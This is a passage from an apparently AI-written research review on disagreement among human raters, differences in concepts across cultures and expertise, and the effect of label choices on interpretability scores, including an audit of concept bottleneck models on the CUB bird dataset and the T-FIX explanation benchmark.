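Researchers could keep all the ratings for each image, since a single answer hides disagreement. The computational linguist Barbara Plank argued for this in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that is genuine, subjective, or due to several plausible answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes later shared tasks that score a system by how closely its predicted distribution of answers matches the observed one, for example by adding up the absolute differences. If 30% of raters say yes and 70% say no, a prediction of 100% no has an error of 0.6, and a prediction of 25% yes has an error of 0.1.

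Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, measured how much disagreement is lost when only the majority answer is kept in two well-known image datasets. CIFAR-10H has 51 ratings for each of 10,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and FER+ has up to ten for each photograph of a facial expression. Raters were unanimous on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H test images and 28.0% of the FER+ test images. The dissenting votes mostly fell on related pairs, such as cat and dog or sadness and a neutral face, rather than being spread at random.

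Image models' uncertainty was a poor substitute for these votes, so researchers who want to know where people disagree will mostly have to ask them. Eight models all agreed on the label for 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images, including many that people disagreed about. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55.

Interpretability scores can already use the share of yes votes as a concept label, but this average also hides differences between raters' concepts. Suppose 1,000 images include 50 dogs and 10 wolves, and a feature is active on all 60. Its correlation with "dog" is 0.91 if the concept excludes wolves and 1.00 if it includes them. If three in ten raters count wolves as dogs, the share of yes votes gives a correlation of 0.96, which corresponds to a concept no rater holds. Reporting the score separately for each group of raters would show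 that the description is exact for some readers and slightly wrong for others.

To do that, researchers have to find the groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy ratings while keeping systematic disagreement. On synthetic data, it recovered the underlying answers better than traditional aggregation. The method depends on researchers having recorded the right facts about the raters, and nobody knows in advance which background, if any, goes with counting wolves as dogs.

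Researchers can also change the question they ask raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers tasks where an item can have several correct ratings, and argues that how researchers collect ratings affects their conclusions about a judge model. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that a format allowing for such cases might improve their own trial.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

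Most disagreement over neuron descriptions may have nothing to do with raters' concepts. Workers who spend a second on each image will make mistakes, and the published crowd study contains good evidence that they do. When three of its authors rated 150 images for each of the ten trial neurons, their kappa was 0.774, compared with the workers' 0.395. If the images were too vague to judge, the authors should have had trouble agreeing too. But the authors had also chosen the concepts, and they work together, so some of their agreement may come from having settled on the same boundaries. In the main study the workers' kappa was even lower, at 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other. Bad descriptions probably contributed, since one method sometimes produced the phrase "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't tell workers what to look for in an image.

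The low rate of unanimity in CIFAR-10H could also come from slips alone, because one slip among 51 raters breaks unanimity. If every image were perfectly clear and each rater slipped 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on 0.98⁵¹ ≈ 36% of images, almost exactly the share observed. This doesn't explain why dissenting votes fall on similar animals, though people may slip more often between things that look alike. FER+ has only ten raters per image, so each would have to slip about 12% of the time to produce the observed 28% unanimity. It seems more likely that people read faces differently.

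A better test compares raters with their own earlier answers. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) repeated some of its ratings after five months. Raters' scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their own earlier scores and 0.673 with other raters' scores. If we treat these correlations as shares of variance, which is only a rough guide, about two-thirds of the disagreement between raters came from people being inconsistent with themselves and about a third from stable differences between people. This evidence mostly supports the sceptic about these images, but the stable differences are too large to ignore.

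On other tasks, more of the disagreement seems to be stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Yet when the same annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Staying within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale, so the contrast with the low agreement between annotators is weaker than it looks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI-written answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. But people can reasonably prefer different answers, so error would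 be expected to explain less of the disagreement there than it does in naming objects.

The split between noise and difference therefore varies with the task, and researchers rarely measure it. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report how consistently raters repeat their own answers. Many of the others had no reason to collect ratings, but 56 is still a small number. The repeat test that Zhou and colleagues gave their single annotator is one exception.

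Repeat ratings would be affordable for neuron descriptions. Repeating every rating in the main crowd study would cost another $2,160, and repeating a sample would cost much less. The same raters would have to return after long enough to forget their answers, and they would need to see several images of each doubtful kind, because one image of a wolf is not enough to tell whether a rater has a rule about wolves. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that the extra work can make raters tired and careless, which would exaggerate the noise.

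Even stable disagreement would need checking, because a rater can misread the instructions the same way twice. Researchers could give the raters an explicit definition, such as "domestic dogs only", and ask again. If the answers converge, the raters had seen the same animals but disagreed about what "dog" covers.

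## How concept boundaries differ between people and cultures

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people categorize everyday items the same way when asked twice. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their answers about them between sessions.

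Verheyen, White and Égré found in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019) that 17% of answers went against the majority, and that students changed 12% of their answers after a month. A later replication found 19% and 10%. If everyone were equally unsure where a concept's boundary lies, and a share q of people gave the minority answer on an item, each person would change their answer with probability 2q(1 − q). Since q is at most one half, this is at least q, so students should have changed at least 17% of their answers. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between people, unless the students remembered their first answers, which seems unlikely with 540 items.

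People can use different criteria for a concept, or the same criterion with different thresholds. Verheyen and colleagues give the example of three people who disagree about whether chess and hiking are sports. One thinks a sport needs competition, while the other two think it needs physical effort but disagree about whether hiking takes enough. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, by Hampton and Passanisi, describes an earlier analysis that found a similar split between two groups. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time and hiking only 40%. The other group showed the reverse pattern. A feature that is active on chess and darts but not on hiking would fit the first group's "sport" much better than the second's.

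People can move between these groups. Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 Belgian students to categorize 132 mostly borderline items twice, a month apart. The students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish, sports and tools. For at least one of six categories, the statistical model placed 73% of the students in a different group the second time. One person can apparently hold two concepts of "sport" and use either, so some differences between people that look stable within a session may not last a month.

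Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, plotted the 1978 data for 482 items and found that the share of yes answers rises along an S-shaped curve as people rate an item more typical of its category. Researchers could therefore predict which images will divide raters by asking other people how typical each image is.

The wording of a description can also move a concept's boundary. In experiments that Hampton (2024) reviews in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82% of another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. Logically, the second percentage shouldn't be higher, because every machine that is also a vehicle is a vehicle. Feature descriptions are often compound phrases too, so adding a qualifier to narrow one may lead raters to accept more cases.

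### Counting the variants of a concept

These experiments don't show how many versions of a concept people hold. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated this for ten common animals and ten American politicians. Each of 1,799 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States got one target, such as "finch", and saw every possible pair of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, they chose which was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered all 36 questions twice and guessed each time how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

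When a question was repeated, workers gave the same answer 88% of the time. The paper reports that agreement between workers averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across targets, and concludes that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be literally true, because the questions had two options, and two randomly chosen people would agree on such questions at least half the time. The 50% figure probably reflects a stricter measure, so the clustering results are a better guide.

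The clustering model sorts people into groups whose members answer alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. It starts with a preference for few groups. Before seeing any answers, it gives a particular division of n people into groups of sizes x₁, x₂, … the probability

(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … ÷ n!

For four people, a single group has prior probability 3! ÷ 4! = 1/4, and a particular split into two pairs has prior probability 1/24. The split therefore becomes more probable than a single group only if the answers are more than six times as likely under it. The model also allows for as much inconsistency between workers as they showed in their own answers, so slips alone should not create extra groups.

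Any sample will miss some variants. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. In its basic form, it adds about f₁² ÷ (2f₂) to the observed number, where f₁ is the number of variants found in only one person and f₂ is the number found in exactly two. If a sample contains ten variants, with four found in only one person and two found in exactly two, the estimate is 10 + 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 14.

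A second experiment used adjectives instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", again answering each one twice. They gave the same answer both times in 86% of cases. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful.

| | Animals | Politicians |
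|---|---|---|
| Variants per word in the sample, from similarity | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Variants per word in the sample, from adjectives | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant, from similarity | 14–70% | 13–33% |

Estimates for the wider population reached about 50 variants in the first experiment and 66 in the second. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. They consider this range conservative because they asked few questions and their participants were fairly alike.

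People were mostly unaware of the variation. They tended to guess that about two-thirds of others would answer as they did, even when almost nobody else had, and they guessed higher only for the answers with the widest agreement. Researchers who choose test concepts because they seem unambiguous, as Oikarinen and colleagues did for their trial, make the same kind of guess.

But people can hold different variants of a concept, in this sense, and still draw its boundary in the same place. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still pick out the same penguins in a set of photographs. Hampton and Passanisi's results suggest that these two kinds of difference are separate. Across five samples, people who gave similar judgments about which examples were typical of a category did not tend to give similar judgments about which features mattered to it.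 Knowing that someone thinks seals are graceful may therefore be little help in predicting which images they would mark as seals.

The number of variants is also less certain than the fact that people's concepts vary. Because workers gave both answers in one session, their views may seem more stable than they are. A clustering model can divide people who differ only by degree into separate groups. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) raise this problem in an earlier study, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, with the example of one person whose "blue" centres on a wavelength of 470 nanometres and another whose "blue" centres on 480.

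That earlier study tested boundaries more directly by asking 104 people to classify awkward cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child and whether dusk is day or night. The estimate was about five variants per word, for everyday and political words alike. Because the researchers chose cases to divide people, the estimate is closer to the maximum disagreement about boundaries than to the disagreement raters would show on ordinary images.

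### Words, boundaries and perception

Comparisons between languages can easily conflate three abilities: having a word for a distinction, using that distinction to sort cases, and perceiving it. A rater could lack a word for a difference and still see it.

Russian has no single everyday word for blue. Speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, timed Russian and English speakers as they told shades of blue apart. Russian speakers were faster when the two shades had different Russian names. This advantage disappeared when they had to do a verbal task at the same time, but not a spatial one, presumably because the verbal task stopped them from silently naming the colours. English speakers showed no such advantage, according to Scientific American's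 *Our Language Affects What We See*. They could still see the difference between the shades, but they had no separate everyday names to help them tell the shades apart.

*Language and Color Perception* summarises earlier experiments in which Korean speakers, but not English speakers, showed an effect at the boundary between two Korean colour terms that English lacks. Yet the two groups had the same discrimination thresholds, meaning they could detect equally small differences in colour.

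Korean has separate verbs for putting something into a tight-fitting space and a loose-fitting one, where English can use "in" for both. *Conceptual precursors to language* (2004) reports that infants from English-speaking homes divided such events into tight and loose fits, as adult Korean speakers do and adult English speakers do not. According to the Harvard Gazette (2004), the English-speaking adults don't notice these categories spontaneously. They can tell a tight ring from a loose one and say so, but their grammar doesn't require them to attend to the difference.

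Other evidence limits how much of this we should attribute to language. In *Why loose rings can be tight*, Korean speakers chose tight-fit terms based partly on the fit they saw and partly on what they knew about the objects, such as that rings usually fit fingers tightly. *Rethinking the Origins of Cross-Language Effects* (2026) found minimal differences between Japanese- and English-speaking children, although Japanese has several verbs for containment where English has one, and English has several for closing garments where Japanese has one.

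When people describe features, noticing a distinction may matter more than having words for it. Suppose a feature is active only on light blue. An English speaker could write "light blue", but may well write "blue", which is too broad. A Russian speaker has to use the word that means light blue specifically.

### The same comments judged in eight regions

Colour and fit are very different from the social concepts that safety researchers often look for in language models. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments on a five-point scale, and each comment received at least three ratings from every region.

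Regional majorities disagreed about whether some comments were offensive. For example, most raters in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian groups found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, but most in the other four groups did not. Davani and colleagues measured these splits by the standard deviation of the eight groups' majority votes, which averaged 0.47 for comments that mention religion, gender or sexual orientation, and 0.41 for comments drawn at random from those that earlier raters had disagreed about.

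The average standard deviation of 0.47 shows that people disagree about these comments, but it doesn't show that regions do. It is close to 0.5, the value for an even split between yes and no, but each region's vote is the majority of only three people, which is a noisy measure of the region. If every rater had tossed a coin, the eight majority votes would still have had an average standard deviation of about 0.46.

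After correction for chance, agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 with raters from other regions. The ratio of within-region to between-region agreement was highest for sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). It was 1.00 for the group covering China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, whose members agreed with outsiders as much as with each other. Regions do differ, but most of the disagreement is between people in the same region. The comments were chosen to be divisive, which lowered all these figures.

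Country may not be the best way to group raters. Davani and colleagues also grouped them by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values, and one of these groups had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's. But other groups based on moral values were no more cohesive than chance would predict, so moral values are not a reliable substitute for region.

Some of the regional difference could also come from raters reading the comments differently rather than from different concepts of offence. All raters said they were fluent in English, but those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say they did not understand a comment, at about 6% of answers compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. People who know a language well may be better at recognising slang they don't know, while others may guess. Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language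 and half used their own, so the dataset could show whether a shared definition brings regions closer together, but the 2024 paper does not report that comparison.

### Who takes part in studies of explanations

Researchers who test explanations of AI systems have paid little attention to such differences. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 48.1% gave no cultural information about their participants, not even a country or region. Of the 107 studies that did, 81.3% sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and 8.4% sampled only people from elsewhere.

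Researchers often generalized beyond the people they had sampled. In 70.1% of those 107 papers, they made at least one claim about people or users in general, and such claims were no more common in papers with more diverse samples. In 93.7% of all 206 papers, researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond to explanations.

These figures show that the field has not checked for cultural differences, but they don't establish whether such differences exist. Peters and Carman argue that they probably do, because psychologists have found that people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often explain behaviour by social roles and circumstances, while Americans more often explain it by a person's beliefs or character. But those experiments were about human behaviour, and Peters and Carman acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed tested whether the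 preference carries over to explanations of AI. Their review also covers user studies of AI decisions in general, and it ends before most of the work on sparse autoencoders.

### One feature, two panels

An invented example shows how a regional difference could affect an interpretability score. In a dataset of 1,000 comments, 60 insult someone, 40 contain friendly swearing between acquaintances, and 50 mock a religion without swearing or insulting anyone in particular. A feature activates equally strongly on the 100 comments with insults or friendly swearing, and on no others.

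Two panels from different regions mark which comments contain "offensive language". Everyone in both panels counts insults. Everyone in panel A also counts all swearing but not mockery of religion, while everyone in panel B counts mockery of religion but not friendly swearing. When they judge a second candidate description, "personal insult", the two panels agree on every comment.

| Description | Panel | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | Correlation |
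|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "offensive language" | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "offensive language" | B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "personal insult" | A and B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The feature is the same in every row, but a researcher would describe it as "offensive language" using panel A's ratings and as "personal insult" using panel B's. Averaging the panels' ratings gives "offensive language" a correlation of 0.87. Like the averaged ratings of wolves, these averages match neither panel's concept.

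Someone from panel B's region who reads the label "offensive language" would expect the feature to activate on the 50 comments that mock religion, but it activates on none of them.

Raters in the same region agreed so little in *D3CODE* that a comparison of real panels would probably show a smaller gap between panels and a lot of disagreement within each one.

### Where the differences matter

Many concrete concepts are widely shared, and most feature descriptions arguably need only these. Even in the Belgian experiment, which used mostly borderline items, every student gave the same answer twice for goldfish, trout, swimming, tennis and hammer. Hampton and Passanisi note that people in one language community must represent meanings in much the same way to communicate. Across a diverse set of languages, *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics* found recurring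 patterns in the length of words like "in" and "on", which it takes as support for a common set of spatial concepts.

This reply works well for clear cases of familiar objects but badly for boundaries. Hampton sorts concepts by what could show that someone has one wrong. Some can be checked against facts about the physical world, and people often defer to science about them, as when they accept that a whale is not a fish. Others can be checked only against how a community uses a word or the rules it has adopted, and a few belong to one person.

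On that basis, variation should matter least for features that respond to typical dogs or hammers, and more for broad categories with many borderline members, such as "tool", "sport" or "vehicle". It should matter most for features described in social or evaluative terms, such as "offensive", "polite", "fair" or "harmful", because no fact outside the community determines who is right. The higher counts of variants for politicians than for animals fit this pattern, but the earlier study's equal counts for everyday and political words do not.

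Some concrete words belong in the middle group too, because the things they name look different from place to place. *From Local Concepts to Universals* (Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) collected images of 20 shared concepts, such as breakfast and funerals, from 50 countries. In its tests, image-retrieval models' top results for "breakfast" were mostly eggs, sausages and toast. A rater who eats rice porridge in the morning might describe a feature active on those images as "fried food" instead of "breakfast". The study tested only models, so this is a guess about raters.

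The evidence that culture affects feature scores is indirect, because neither the crowd studies by Bau, Zimmermann, Oikarinen and their colleagues nor *CLIP-Dissect* compared how people from different cultures rate the same feature descriptions. Researchers could run a fairly cheap first test by repeating part of an existing crowd study with a second panel in another region, keeping the images and descriptions the same and asking some questions twice. English-only descriptions would limit the panel to people who read English well, but translation can itself change a concept's boundary, as Barriuso found when two different Spanish words were both translated as "screen".

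## Expert and lay concepts

People who grow up in the same country and speak the same language can hold different concepts because they do different work. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, compared how Itzaj Maya in Guatemala, American students and American specialists reason about plants and animals. They remark that the differences within a culture were often more striking than those between cultures.

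### Finer distinctions

Most people who see a robin call it a "bird", not an "animal" or a "robin". Psychologists call this middle level of naming the basic level. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested whether experts use a different basic level. For each experiment they recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts from local organisations, all with at least ten years' experience. Nobody was an expert in both, so each group could serve as novices in the other's subject.

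In the first experiment, participants listed the characteristics of categories such as "bird" and "robin". Tanaka and Taylor counted only characteristics that were new at each level, so "has wings" did not count for "robin" if the person had already listed it for "bird". In their own subject, experts added almost as many new characteristics for the specific kinds as for the general category, but they added far fewer for specific kinds outside it.

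In the second experiment, participants named pictures as quickly as they could.

| Participants and pictures | Specific name, such as "robin" or "beagle" | General name, "bird" or "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird experts naming birds | 74% | 26% |
| Dog experts naming dogs | 40% | 60% |
| Both groups, outside their subject | 21% | 76% |

The missing 3% in the last row are pictures whose specific name the participant didn't know. Novices gave the general name in 76% of cases, saying "dog" even though they knew a word such as "beagle". A person who describes a feature too broadly may therefore know the narrower word, and might give it if asked.

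Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the gap between bird and dog experts arose because birdwatching consists largely of telling species apart, while dog experts mostly breed, train or groom one or two breeds. Only one participant had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures.

An invented example shows how raters' lack of expertise could affect a score. In a set of 1,000 bird photographs, 100 show yellow birds, and 20 of those show yellow warblers. A feature is active only on the 20 warblers. A birdwatcher would describe it as "yellow warbler", which has a correlation of 1.00 with the feature, while a lay person might write "yellow bird", which has a correlation of 0.43. If lay raters check both descriptions and accept every yellow bird as a yellow warbler because they can't tell the difference, both descriptions score 0.43, and the scores can't be used to identify the correct one.

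### Different grounds for similarity

Experts also differ from lay people, and from each other, in what they consider a good example of a category. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area (five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten park maintenance workers) and 20 students to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 species was.

Students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar the species was, with a correlation of 0.88 when other factors were held constant. Experts preferred tall trees and marked down "weed trees", which grow where they aren't wanted, drop branches and clog gutters. The Amur maple, a small tree that few students had heard of, came first in their ranking, probably because they knew other maples, but the experts ranked it 46th. The experts ranked the tulip tree 18th, while the students ranked it last.

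The three professions differed too. Weediness mattered to all of them, but height reliably predicted only the ratings of taxonomists (0.60) and landscapers (0.57), not those of maintenance workers (0.26). Lynch and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which experts sorted the same 48 species into groups that "go together by nature". The taxonomists' groups matched the scientific classification almost perfectly. Landscapers also made groups such as street trees and shade trees, and maintenance workers grouped the weed trees together.

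These differences concern which trees are typical and which are similar, not what counts as a tree, and everyone may have agreed that all 48 species were trees. But they could still affect what a describer thinks a feature's top examples have in common, so whether a feature is recognisable can depend on the rater's job. Suppose the top examples show a tree of heaven, a box elder, a white mulberry and a Siberian elm. They belong to four botanical families, so a taxonomist might conclude that the feature responds to unrelated things. The experts who sorted trees often put all four among the weed trees, so a maintenance worker might recognise the pattern at once.

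A person's job also does not determine a single way of grouping things. The taxonomists did not group weed trees together when sorting, but they rated weedy trees lower in the later study. The kind of similarity raters use can depend on the question researchers ask.

### How bird photographs got their concept labels

The bird dataset CUB, for which Collins and colleagues collected graded ratings, is an example of lay people supplying concept labels for an expert's subject. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, published 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the bird has a curved beak.

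CUB is the standard test for concept bottleneck models, which make a prediction in two steps. From an image x, the model first computes a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a fixed list, and it then predicts the species from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The list of scores ĉ is called the bottleneck because everything the model uses to choose the species ŷ is supposed to pass through it. A user can read the scores to see why the model chose a species. They can also correct a score, for example by setting "curved beak" to 0, and see whether the prediction changes. The concepts have names before training starts, unlike sparse autoencoder features, which get their descriptions afterward. Training on concept labels is meant to make each score match its name.

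Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined where those labels came from and what models learn from them. For each photograph, one Mechanical Turk worker marked every attribute as present or absent, with a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues turned these marks into the version that most researchers now use. They assigned an attribute to every photograph of a species if workers had marked it as present in most of them, and to none otherwise. They then dropped attributes that applied to too few species, which left 112.

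The vote for a species combines about 59 marks from workers, each for a different photograph, whereas in the majority votes described earlier several raters judge the same image. So the vote removes real differences between birds along with the workers' mistakes. If 35 photographs of a species show red males and 24 show brown females, all 59 get the concept label "red".

Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the original per-image labels and found they matched on about 82% of image–concept pairs. For an average photograph, about 20 of the 112 labels therefore conflict with what the worker marked. Workers' uncertainty doesn't explain these conflicts. When the researchers kept only the marks with the highest certainty, they lost nearly half the pairs and agreement rose only to 84%.

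In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts, the worker had marked an attribute as present that was labeled absent for the species. Voting would produce this pattern by dropping the plumage attributes of the less photographed sex, but workers marking attributes they can't see would also produce it. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker had marked attributes of the body and tail.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how much the attributes reveal about the species. They trained three kinds of classifier on the per-image labels, without the photographs. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They left out the species-level labels because each species has its own fixed combination of 112 marks, which a classifier could simply match to the species.

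Published bottleneck models exceed 70% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard one on the species-level labels, and it reached 72.6%. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict limit, because the workers made mistakes and a photograph contains shades and shapes that a yes-or-no mark leaves out. But the gap is large enough that the named concepts are unlikely to account for all of the models' accuracy.

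### What the models use in place of the concepts

Saralajew and colleagues also trained a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score and uses those numbers to predict the species. It identified 76.9% of the birds. A simple classifier that received only the model's concept scores reached 69.7%, and one that received the extra numbers reached 75.0%. Some of the model's accuracy therefore depends on information that a user who inspects the scores doesn't see.

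That still leaves nearly 70% from the scores alone, far more than the workers' labels could support. To find out why, Saralajew and colleagues trained models in which each score could depend only on a small patch of the image.

| Area of the image behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of it | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
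| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the scores contained about as much information about the species as the workers' labels did. Most of the extra information had come from other parts of the picture. The table doesn't show exactly how much, because small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to detect, and the networks differed in other ways.

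A model can base a concept's score on a small patch in the wrong part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues located the patch that produced each score and checked whether it was near the body part named in the concept. For a model trained on species-level labels, it was for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model usually based its scores for the body, wings and tail on the head, which is the most useful part for telling species apart. Training on per-image labels changed the figures to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but tails and legs remained below 10%.

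A test on the concept embedding model gave a similar result. When the researchers blurred the part that a concept names, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model had used something there that the concept's score did not reflect.

These findings explain why near-perfect concept accuracy is a warning sign. A model that predicted exactly what the workers marked would match the species-level labels on only 82% of pairs. The models in the audit matched about 95%, and Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can do this only by recognising the species and then predicting its typical attributes, whether or not they are visible.

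That argument is slightly too strong, because some of the conflicts must be workers' mistakes, and a model that was right about every bird would match on more than 82%. The patch and blurring tests are better evidence, since they don't depend on how often the workers were right. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, since it failed both sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues applied.

### Two meanings of "orange feet"

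A birdwatcher might not object to a model that infers feet from a head. Someone who recognises a puffin by its bill knows that it has orange feet, even when they are hidden. In a field guide, "orange feet" describes the species, but the CUB workers answered questions about the bird in the photograph. Majority voting turned their answers into something closer to the field guide's concept, under the same name.

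Users can be misled if they don't know which meaning applies. Someone who sees no feet in the picture may set the score for "orange feet" to 0 to remove an unsupported claim. If the model has learned to use that score as evidence about the whole bird, the correction makes it less likely to identify the bird as a puffin. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections, so how often this happens is unknown.

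The same ambiguity would affect scores for feature descriptions. Suppose 60 of 1,000 photographs show puffins, the puffins' feet are visible in 30 of those, and no other bird in the set has orange feet. Two features have the same description, "orange feet".

| The feature is active on | Correlation with species-level labels | Correlation with per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 puffins | 1.00 | 0.70 |
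| The 30 puffins with visible feet | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A feature that detects puffins scores higher than one that detects feet under species-level labels, but lower under per-image labels. A researcher who downloads the processed dataset adopts the species-level meaning that a field guide uses, perhaps without knowing it.

### Explanations scored by what specialists look for

The CUB workers were not chosen for their knowledge of birds. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) began with specialists instead. It scored the explanations that language models write for their own answers. This is a different task from describing internal features, but *T-FIX* is a rare attempt to replace general human approval with the standards of particular professions.

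The benchmark covers seven tasks. Five doctors, three cosmologists and two psychologists helped write the criteria. For each task, a language model first searched the research literature and drafted a list of things a specialist would look for. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one criterion is that patients over 65 are at higher risk. The experts then removed, added and revised criteria, but left about 90% of the drafted ones unchanged. This may mean that the drafts were good, or that people tend to accept a plausible list.

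A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the answer.
3. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to, and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. It gives each claim the highest rating among its groups and averages over all the claims, counting rejected and unmatched ones as 0.

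A model might explain a high risk of sepsis with five claims. Two of them, that the patient has a high temperature and that the patient is breathing fast, together satisfy a criterion that requires at least two warning signs, so each gets 1. "The patient is elderly" gets 0.5 because it doesn't give an age. "The patient looks distressed" gets 0 because nothing in the record supports it, and a remark about the patient's height gets 0 because it matches no criterion. The explanation scores 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.50. Havaldar and colleagues added the step of grouping claims after experts pointed out that one symptom may mean little without another.

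The current version of the study tests six models available in January 2026 on 100 examples per task. The table gives the range of their average scores when the prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation.

| Field | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmology | Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter | 0.74–0.90 |
| Cosmology | Classify an object from its changing brightness | 0.63–0.89 |
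| Psychology | Rate the politeness of a conversation | 0.83–0.89 |
| Psychology | Name the emotion in an online comment | 0.87–0.92 |
| Medicine | Find safe and unsafe areas in an image from gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 |
| Medicine | Predict cardiac arrest from a heart trace | 0.32–0.68 |
| Medicine | Predict sepsis from health records | 0.36–0.56 |

Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not consistently help. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that medical reasoning is harder for the models because it combines several pieces of evidence. The medical criteria may also be stricter, since many of them specify thresholds or combinations of signs, so scores from different fields aren't directly comparable.

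The scores had no consistent relation to whether the answers were right. On the emotion task, explanations scored 0.87 or higher, although no model named the correct emotion for more than 41% of the comments. A model can evidently cite the cues that a psychologist would cite and still draw the wrong conclusion. With 100 examples per task, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, so it could have missed weak relations.

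The score also doesn't account for what an explanation leaves out. An explanation whose only claim fully matches one criterion gets 1.00, even if a doctor would have wanted it to mention four other signs. Rating only a feature's top examples has a similar problem.

To check the judge model, Havaldar and colleagues had six annotators review 35 explanations. The experts had trained these annotators, who were co-authors and doctoral students in machine learning. The annotators found 92% of the judge model's ratings against the criteria correct, but agreed only modestly with one another (kappa of about 0.41). The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and mostly agreed with the judge model. Some of their objections concerned context. In one conversation, the judge model accepted the word "we" as a full sign of solidarity, but the psychologists gave it only partial credit because the speaker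 meant an institution.

### Matching raters to users

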